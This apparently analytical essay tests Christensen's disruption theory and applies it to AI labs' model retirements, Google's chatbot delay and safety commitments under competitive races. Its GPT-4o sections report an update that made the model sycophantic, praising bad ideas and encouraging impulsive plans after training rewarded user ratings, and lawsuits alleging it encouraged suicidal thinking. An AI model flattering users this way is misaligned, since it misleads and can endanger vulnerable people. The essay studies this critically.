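Christensen's predictions have also gone wrong in disk drives, the industry he is best known for studying. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive, as earlier firms had ignored earlier small drives. When an executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had described. But the 1.8-inch drive died out, and the larger sizes survived. Seagate's late start with 3.5-inch drives did not ruin it either, and in 1996 it bought Conner, the start-up that had beaten it to that market.

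In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) avoided hand-picking cases by studying all 36 major technologies in seven markets. They called it a "lower attack" when a new technology entered the market performing worse than the dominant one on the feature most customers cared about. Christensen expected incumbents to be caught unprepared in this situation.

The study counted a technology disruption whenever a new technology overtook the dominant one in performance, and a firm disruption whenever a company using the new technology overtook the leading company in market share. Newcomers whose technology entered with lower performance than the dominant one caused only 8% of the technology disruptions and 25% of the firm disruptions. Incumbents were significantly more likely than newcomers to cause a disruption. Contrary to Christensen's description, technologies that entered with lower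 performance were not cheaper.

A quarter of the cases in which a market leader lost its place is still a sizable share, and the definitions leave out some events that matter here. Sood and Tellis count a technology as new only if it rests on a different scientific principle. A 3.5-inch magnetic drive works on the same principle as a 5.25-inch one, so the transitions on which Christensen built his theory would not count. Their method also records no disruption of a firm when the market leader itself builds the largest share in the new technology, which is what happens when an incumbent successfully replaces its own product. The incumbents who disrupt a market in their data may therefore be established firms taking business from a different, larger firm, which is much less painful than taking it from themselves.

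Christensen maintained that statistical tests are too crude for his theory and that detailed case histories support it. Christensen et al. (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, add that people still widely misunderstand the theory's core concepts. They have something of a point, as the mismatch over disk drives shows. But the expert interviews were detailed case histories, and they also went against his theory. His account of how Seagate's managers allocated money and engineers is still a plausible explanation of that case, but the theory has done poorly at predicting what incumbents in general will do.

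### Kodak, Intel and Netflix

Kodak is the usual example of a company that protected its old product until it was too late. Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, and a 1981 internal study warned that digital photography could replace film, though not for about ten years. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Film was extremely profitable, and Kodak's managers knew that digital photography could replace it, so this looks like the replacement effect rather than the kind of oversight Christensen described.

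But Kodak did eventually launch the successor, and by 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Digital cameras earned far less than film, however. Anyone could buy the main components, so dozens of electronics companies entered the market, and then phones took over most of it. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, has argued that the company's skills in chemical manufacturing were of little use in the new business. An earlier launch might have given Kodak a few better years, but it probably could not have replaced the profits from film. Kodak's delay may therefore have been less of a mistake than it looks, since a company that expects to lose its profits either way has good reason to collect them for as long as it can.

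Intel abandoned the product it was first known for. It began as a maker of memory chips and in 1974 had more than four-fifths of the market for DRAM, the main type. By 1984, after Japanese manufacturers had entered the market, its share had fallen to a few per cent. In 1985 its leaders decided to leave DRAM and concentrate on microprocessors. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later described asking its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do in their place, and Moore answering that he would get the company out of memory.

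By 1985 Intel had little memory profit left to protect, although its exit from the business is often told as an example of bold leadership. Robert Burgelman, a management scholar who studied the decision, found that Intel had in practice been leaving memory for years. It allocated its scarce factory capacity to whichever chips earned the most per silicon wafer, which had been shifting production towards microprocessors well before the executives decided to exit. A similar habit of favouring the best margins had deprived the successor product of resources at Seagate, but at Intel it deprived the old product because the successor already earned more.

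Netflix is the closest example of a company deliberately undermining a profitable product. It rented out DVDs by post, and in 2007 it began offering its subscribers streaming at no extra charge. In 2011 it began charging separately for the two services, which raised the price of having both by as much as 60%. It also announced that it would move DVDs into a separate company called Qwikster. Customers were furious, and Netflix lost about 800,000 US subscribers in one quarter. It dropped the Qwikster plan within weeks.

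This was expensive, because DVDs were still much more profitable than streaming. In the last quarter of 2011, Netflix kept roughly half of its US DVD revenue as profit before overheads, but only roughly a tenth of its US streaming revenue. Its managers were giving up reliable income because they believed customers would soon move to streaming anyway. Yet even Netflix kept mailing DVDs until September 2023, 16 years after it began streaming, and the profits helped pay for the transition.

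### When incumbents replace their own products

Incumbents are most likely to replace their own product when its profit is already disappearing, as Intel's was. Drug companies were most likely to drop a competing project when their own drug still had many years of protected sales ahead. Rivals are the obvious cause of disappearing profit, but in the disk drive industry they sped up incumbents' launches only while there was still something to gain from being early. Once the market for the new drive was crowded, most of the incumbents that had not yet launched one gave up on it.

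Incumbents also find it easier to replace a product when the successor earns as much and appeals to the same customers, because their ordinary budgeting already favours it. Conner was in this position when it launched its 2.5-inch drive for laptop makers who were already its customers. Kodak, by contrast, had a successor that would earn less than the old product even if everything went well.

Incumbents find it easier to launch a successor when they can go on selling the old product too. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, studied how seven pairs of old and new technologies spread across 105 countries. Earlier models had assumed that people give up the old technology at the same rate as they adopt the new one. They estimated the two rates separately and found that many people keep both for a long time, particularly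 in developed countries. They conclude that managers often don't have to choose between the two products, though they also found that dominant incumbents frequently fail once a new technology takes off. (Tellis is a co-author of four of the studies described here, all of them sceptical of the idea that incumbents are doomed, so they are not fully independent of one another.)

An incumbent that can sell both products may also be able to wait. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which an incumbent that could not respond at first can switch to the new technology later and share the market with the newcomer. Seagate did something similar. Waiting is riskier when customers abandon the old product quickly, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that managers tend to underestimate how many will.

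To replace a product, a company has to persuade or overrule the people who depend on it. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* describes earlier work by Dow and Perotti on why this is hardest at successful companies. Because a market leader has profits to fall back on, groups inside it can make a change difficult for everyone else, and managers who expect a fight may not attempt it. The resistance weakens only when the company's survival is at stake. If that is right, a company is least able to replace its best product when it could most easily pay for the transition.

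Almost all of these conditions concern launching something new, not withdrawing a product that still makes money. None of the companies described here withdrew such a product purely by choice. Intel left a market where it was already beaten, and Netflix kept its DVD service for as long as enough people wanted it. The drug companies kept their existing products and stopped the successors.

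## Do AI labs retire their best-selling models?

AI labs replace their best-selling models much faster than disk drive makers or Kodak replaced their products. Anthropic now usually stops selling a model to developers 12 to 14 months after launch, and OpenAI has removed one from ChatGPT after only four months. By then most customers have typically moved to a successor, so the lab loses little by retiring the old model. Replacing a product was harder for Google, whose chatbots threatened its search business, and for OpenAI, because some customers refused to give up an old model, GPT-4o, even as evidence grew that it could harm people.

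### How fast models replace each other

Anthropic retires models in two steps. It first deprecates a model, which still works but has a recommended replacement and a retirement date. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before that date, after which their requests to the model fail. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and counts each model's age from the date in its full name, which is close to its launch date.

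| Claude model | Date in name | Retirement date | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Anthropic says it retires models to free computing power for new ones. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. These reasons are commercial and technical, and Anthropic lists safety risks among the drawbacks of retirement, along with researchers' loss of models they were studying. It hopes to make its past models available again one day.

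OpenAI withdraws old models from most ChatGPT users within months, but more slowly from its other customers. It launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But it kept selling GPT-5.1 to developers, who may have built software around it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that large organisations can keep some older models in ChatGPT for a limited period.

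More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, an article about the company's October 2026 prospectus. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the same figure but appears to draw on the same story, so it is not independent confirmation.

Neither article names the quarter. The prospectus covered the company's finances in detail only to the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). That suggests the second quarter, but the prospectus also contained some figures up to September, including how much revenue came from the five largest customers.

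The quarter matters because a company growing this fast could reach 80% without any customer switching models. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times the figure a year earlier. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, which implies about $3.4 billion for the second half of that year and between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion for the last quarter. If customers had kept spending that last-quarter amount on the same models, those models would have brought in only 15% to 29% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Growth could therefore explain most or all of the 80%.

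If the figure refers to the third quarter, some customers must have switched to newer models. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, or 28% of its third-quarter revenue, so older models would have kept more than a quarter of sales if nobody had switched. In either case, Anthropic had much more to gain from new models than to lose on old ones.

### Why labs have little to gain by waiting

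Holding back a new product to protect an old one works only if the old one stays profitable, and AI models don't stay profitable for long. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute cited by TechCentral.ie. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. If the decline was steady, the price halved every four to five months.

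In the earlier example, the incumbent gained only 30 by launching the successor, because it would otherwise have kept a profit of 100. If falling prices will cut that profit to 40 anyway, launching is worth 90. The incumbent doesn't need to know which rival will overtake it, or even whether any particular rival is about to launch.

Labs have also been cutting their own prices. In July OpenAI made one of its flagship models 80% cheaper, and Anthropic followed in September with a 20% cut for Claude Opus. Muppidi and Hirsch add that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Anthropic has also committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how well its models sell.

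There is some sign that a lab's sales suffer when its models fall behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentions claims that demand is usually weak in those months. This is one commentator's judgement, and nobody has separated the two effects.

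The main counterargument is that customers switch suppliers less readily than the price figures suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to 12 months, but that switching suppliers remains costly because businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into their systems. Spending on Vercel, a platform that lets developers choose among models, partly supports this argument. In August, open models processed more than half of the text there, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money.

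That gives Anthropic a profit worth protecting, but customers are tied to the tool more than to the model inside it. Anthropic can put a new model into Claude Code and keep the customer's subscription. Most new models are what Christensen called sustaining innovations, which he found established firms were good at. The replacement effect should therefore be weak when one model succeeds another from the same lab, though it could still be strong when a model threatens some other product.

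### Google's chatbots and its search business

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2020 it published a paper on Meena, a conversational model, but declined to offer a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. It announced a larger successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Two of the lead researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try the chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2023 that executives refused, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

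Google had good reasons to be careful. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) found that further training on human ratings made Google's model safer and more factual, but that it still did worse than people on both measures. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, and Meta had taken down its science model Galactica after three days in November 2022. CNBC reported that shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively.

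But Google also had a very profitable product to protect in search advertising, which brought in about $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue. Google earns most of this when people click on ads shown with a list of links, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for ads. Chatbots also cost more to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google therefore faced a problem similar to Kodak's with digital cameras, because the new product was likely to earn less than the one it replaced.

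Google's decision to keep LaMDA out of Google Assistant is some evidence that it acted partly out of caution. Assistant carried little advertising, so protecting search revenue was less of a reason to keep LaMDA out of it. This is not conclusive, because people who got good answers from Assistant might have searched less.

Google's response to ChatGPT's success suggests that caution was not the whole explanation. In January 2023 Nico Grant reported in The New York Times that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and had created a fast track for its internal reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, in February and opened it to the public in March. Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it. They also reported that the head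 of AI governance, Jen Gennai, had overruled reviewers who thought it was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting to release its own chatbot, though it did not make that chatbot any safer. Mistakes could still hurt Google, as when a factual error in Bard's first advertisement helped wipe about $100 billion off Alphabet's market value in a day. ChatGPT may, however, have lowered the risk to Google's reputation somewhat by showing that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes.

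Google's concern for safety is hard to separate from its interest in protecting search, because an unreliable chatbot could also have damaged people's trust in its search engine. Most of the public evidence comes from interviews and leaked discussions, and it includes no internal forecast that treats lost search sales as a cost of releasing a chatbot. The most plausible reading is that Google's concerns about safety and reputation were genuine, and that its search profits let it act on them without giving up much until a rival appeared.

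If Google feared for its search revenue, those fears have so far proved exaggerated. In May 2024 it began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the usual links, to users across the United States. By July 2025 the summaries had more than two billion monthly users worldwide. Google sells advertising alongside and within them, and told investors in 2025 that they made money at about the same rate as ordinary results. Its search advertising revenue rose to about $225 billion in 2025, 38% more than in 2022.

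Much of the cost seems to have fallen on the websites that Google links to. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. (People may see summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries did not necessarily cause the whole difference.)

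Nobody can observe what Google would have earned without competition from chatbots. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing. Google has kept its advertisers largely by putting AI answers inside its existing search engine, whereas Kodak could not build digital photography into film.

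### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, after safety testing that some of its staff considered rushed, and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

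OpenAI explained the technical cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Developers train a model partly by rewarding the answers they want. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It relied on the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The measure that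 favoured release was therefore close to what a subscription business wants to increase.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Safety was part of the reason, but so was quality, since users were openly mocking the model. The withdrawal cost OpenAI little, because customers kept the earlier version of GPT-4o and the company did not have to stop selling anything. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

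### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It did so mainly for commercial and technical reasons. It had a stronger model to offer, and it wanted to replace a long menu of models with one system that would choose how to answer each question. There was also a safety argument for the change, because in OpenAI's own tests GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time, compared with under 6% for the main GPT-5 model.

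OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying users, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the same style as people-pleasing. The people-pleasing that OpenAI had been trying to reduce was thus hard to separate from the style that made these customers loyal.

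OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is the clearest case of commercial pressure putting a model back on sale despite a known safety weakness. A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. Yet OpenAI probably broke no promise, because its Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the promise it made after the April update applied to launches, not to models that had already been on sale for over a year.

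On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In November seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, alleged that the company had released GPT-4o too early and designed it to keep people engaged. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing that update could not have addressed all of the plaintiffs' complaints.

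OpenAI looked for ways to reduce the risk without removing the model again. In September 2025 it began sending sensitive conversations to a more careful model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some subscribers complained that they were not getting what they paid for. The change restricted a product still on sale, and it probably cost OpenAI much less than a withdrawal would have.

### The final retirement from ChatGPT

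On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The first reason is partly technical, because by OpenAI's account the newer models could now do what GPT-4o's users wanted, and the second is commercial. OpenAI also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people use.

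The 0.1% somewhat understates the model's following, because OpenAI had offered it only to subscribers since August. If about 8.5% of users were paying, as in late 2026, then 0.1% of all users would be roughly 1.2% of subscribers. People who used GPT-4o only occasionally would add to that. The group is still small, and many of its members would presumably have kept paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI gave up far less revenue in February than it had stood to lose in August.

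OpenAI did not mention sycophancy, the April update or the lawsuits in its announcement. That is only weak evidence that safety played no part, since a company being sued over a product has good reason not to call it dangerous. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o to developers, which makes a purely safety-based explanation less likely, though the developers' customers may not be the people who had grown attached to the model in ChatGPT. The timing fits the commercial explanation best. OpenAI had known about the model's sycophancy for nine months and had faced lawsuits over it for five, but did not retire the model until hardly anyone was using it.

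## Does a safety commitment pose the same choice as a successor product?

A safety commitment poses only partly the same choice as a successor product. Both require a company to accept a fairly certain cost now for an uncertain benefit later, and few paying customers argue for either at the start. But a successor eventually earns its own revenue, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people who have never bought anything from the lab. Rivals also take business from a firm that fails to replace its product, whereas a firm may lose customers to rivals by keeping a safeguard.

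### What the two have in common

Seagate's executives dropped the 3.5-inch drive because their customers had not asked for it and the same engineers could earn the company more on other work. A lab's safety team faces much the same problem when it asks for staff or computing power. The product team can name customers waiting for the next model, while the safety team can only estimate that its work will make an accident less likely, and if that work succeeds, there is no visible result. A manager who ranks the two requests by expected revenue will choose the product, even if she cares about safety.

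The safety team's estimate is also much rougher than a sales forecast. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. Nobody can check these judgements against past results, because the worst outcomes have not happened yet.

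Christensen's account, in which ordinary budgeting deprives a project of resources though nobody set out to stop it, therefore applies fairly well to safety work. The replacement effect applies differently, because it gives a firm a reason to hold back a new model, which a launch condition also requires. Economists usually treat this effect as a fault in the market, but it reduces the profit a firm gives up by waiting. In the earlier example, a promise to wait would have cost an incumbent with no rival only 30 a year.

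### Where the comparison breaks down

A successor product wins more support within the company once it sells. When Conner's 3.5-inch drives were selling well, people there presumably needed little persuading that small drives deserved engineers. A safeguard brings in no revenue of its own, even if it works year after year, and a manager looking for savings may start to wonder whether the company ever needed it.

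Outsiders also bear much of the harm when a safeguard is missing. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, patients would suffer most, and courts could not make the lab pay more than it owns. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

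Other labs would also lose money after an accident. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A lab that prevents an accident therefore protects its rivals' sales without being paid for it, and a careful lab can be harmed by another lab's carelessness.

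Mistakes about successor products are easier to repair than mistakes about safety. Seagate shipped its small drives three years late and later bought the start-up that had beaten it. A lab cannot recover a model that thieves have copied, or undo an attack that a model made possible. A lab that delays a release can still release the model later, and the lab itself gets some of the benefit of waiting. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it may discover only after release what a model can do, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

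The most important difference is the effect of competition. In the earlier example, a rival that is certain to launch raises the cost of waiting from 30 to 90. That pressure is good for customers who want the successor, but it makes a promise to wait harder to keep. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its prospectus, Yeni Şafak reported, warning that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. More competitors might have made Kodak move faster, but they would probably not make AI labs more careful.

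### When is a delay worth it to the lab?

A lab that cares only about its own finances should delay a model if

*p × s × L > C*

Here *p* is the amount by which the delay would lower the probability of serious harm, *L* is the total loss if the harm occurs, *s* is the share of that loss the lab would bear, and *C* is what the delay would cost the lab. If the lab fixes nothing and learns nothing during the delay, *p* is zero, however dangerous the model is.

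For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if

*p × L > K*

where *K* is the cost of the delay to everyone. The share *s* drops out because somebody bears every part of the loss. *K* also differs from *C*. When sales move to a rival, the lab loses them but society does not. On the other hand, customers usually get more out of a new model than they pay for it, and the lab has no financial reason to count that part of what they lose by waiting. A model that speeds up medical research might be worth far more to patients than to the company selling it. So a selfish lab could in principle delay for too long, though this seems unlikely when the possible harm is a catastrophe and the lab would bear only a small share of it.

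Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion, to the lab and to society alike. The harm would cost $500 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the lab would bear a fifth of that, or $100 billion. The lab will delay only if delaying lowers the probability of harm by more than one percentage point, while society would want the delay if it lowered the probability by more than 0.2 points. If the delay would lower it by half a point, the lab saves $1 billion by launching but adds $2.5 billion to the expected loss, of which other people bear $2 billion.

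Founders and employees who care about strangers will act as if *s* were larger. The law also gives Anthropic some reason to act this way, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, as its registration statement explains.

### What would a delay cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. The other figures in this example are assumptions. A successor would raise revenue by 20%, or about $0.26 billion a week, from the day it launches, and the lab is considering a four-week delay. In the version with a rival, the rival launches at the start of the delay and takes 10% of Anthropic's existing sales, or $0.13 billion a week, for 26 weeks. The final column again uses a potential loss to the lab of $100 billion.

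| Decision | Total revenue lost | Reduction in risk needed to justify it to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the successor for four weeks, and customers stay | $1.0 billion | 1.0 percentage point |
| Delay it for four weeks, and a rival takes some customers | $4.4 billion | 4.4 points |
| Withdraw all current products for four weeks, and every customer returns | $5.2 billion | 5.2 points |

If customers stay, Anthropic still takes in $1.3 billion a week from existing sales during the delay, whereas a start-up whose only product was the delayed model would have no income. With a rival in the market, the four-week delay costs more than four times as much as it would if customers stayed, and almost as much as shutting down every product for the same period.

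Of the $4.4 billion the lab would lose, about $3.4 billion would go to the rival, so the delay would still cost society roughly $1 billion. The delay would still be worthwhile for society if it lowered the probability of harm by more than about 0.2 percentage points. For it to be worthwhile for the lab, the reduction would now have to be more than 20 times as large.

But if the rival launches a model that is just as dangerous, criminals can use that one instead, and Anthropic's delay might prevent very little harm. The delay could then be a poor choice for society as well. How much harm it prevents depends on how well the rival protects its model against misuse, which Anthropic may not know.

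Anthropic would lose about 10% of its sales if its five largest customers, who brought in about 21% of third-quarter revenue, moved half of their use to a competitor. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use, and many of them can cut their spending by using Claude less, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

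Lost profit would be only slightly less than lost revenue. Anthropic's gross margin was 85%, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, so each dollar of lost sales would save only about 15 cents in direct costs. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic also owes most of its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing power, though during a delay it could use some of the spare capacity for research.

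### How races erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) shows how rivalry can lead teams to take risks they would not take alone. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

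Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *S*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *S − d*. Winning this way is worth about *S − d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*S*. The follower will therefore choose the lower level whenever *eS* is greater than *d*, so the leader must keep its own safety at or below *d/e* to stay ahead.

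With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team values the other's safe victory half as much as its own (*e* = 0.5), the leader can maintain a level of 0.4. If *e* is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

More teams make this version of the race more dangerous, because the leader's margin shrinks. If capabilities are random within a fixed range, the gap between the best two teams averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. AI labs publish test scores with almost every launch, so their situation is probably closest to the most dangerous version of the model.

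Armstrong's model assumes a single race with one winner, but the AI market has not worked like that so far. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. A lab that launches a month late can recover with its next release, so it has less reason to cut corners than a team in the model. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If labs believe that the first to succeed at this will stay ahead, they have a strong reason to behave like Armstrong's teams, even if that belief is wrong.

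Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company is tempted to cut corners even though all would be better off if none did. The table shows invented payoffs for one lab whose rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops its safeguards |
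|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its safeguards | 100 | 70 |
| Lab drops its safeguards | 120 | 80 |

Here the lab gains by dropping its safeguards, whether or not its rival does the same. But if both drop them, each gets 80, whereas each would get 100 if both kept them.

Askell and her co-authors list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change the payoffs: more benefit from being careful together (raising the 100), less harm to a lab that is careful alone (raising the 70), less advantage for a lab that cuts corners alone (lowering the 120), and worse consequences when everyone cuts corners (lowering the 80). The other is trust that rivals will cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, trust wouldn't change the lab's choice, because the lab would drop its safeguards even if it were certain that the rival would keep its own. But if customers would leave a lab that cut corners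 alone, lowering the 120 to 95, the lab should keep its safeguards if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes two proposals Amodei made in September 2026. The first would give outside evaluators the same access to a lab's models as its employees, so that they could verify its safety practices. Under the second, the labs would voluntarily cooperate on slowing down, with a legal waiver from the US government because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Altman promised to match the access for evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators regardless but will not slow down on its own. This is what we would expect from the table, because a lab builds trust and gives up little by letting evaluators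 in, but gives up a lot by being the only careful lab.

### Why promises lose force over time

A company can make a promise sincerely but find it harder to keep later, when doing so requires a sacrifice. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). To discourage people from building on a flood plain, a government may announce that it will not build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better policy. If people foresee this, they will ignore the announcement and build.

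A safety promise brings most of its benefits early, for instance by attracting staff who want to work at a careful company or by reassuring regulators. Any cost comes later, and for Anthropic the potential cost has grown with its revenue. Its 2024 revenue was $386 million, according to Business Standard, so four weeks without sales would have cost it about $30 million on average. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, the same four weeks without sales would cost $5.2 billion, about 175 times as much.

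Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) compares Anthropic's promises with its value. The company was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, when it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and $380 billion in February 2026, when it removed that promise. The blog does not claim that the rising value caused the change. Growth alone would be a weak explanation, because it also gave the company far more to lose from a disaster. By May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, about 240 times its 2023 value. In the delay rule, the cost of waiting and the lab's own potential loss had both grown by a factor of a few hundred.

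Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches. His argument holds up to a point under the delay rule. A lab loses more by waiting when a rival is close, and waiting achieves less if that rival would release a similar model anyway. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on the company, concedes that this defence is substantive.

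Kaplan's argument justifies not pausing alone better than it excuses having promised to pause. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when a lab would rather continue. If a lab will reconsider whenever its rivals are close, outsiders should have treated the promise as conditional from the start. Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will ever pause.

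A lab can also weaken a safety commitment less openly. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised.

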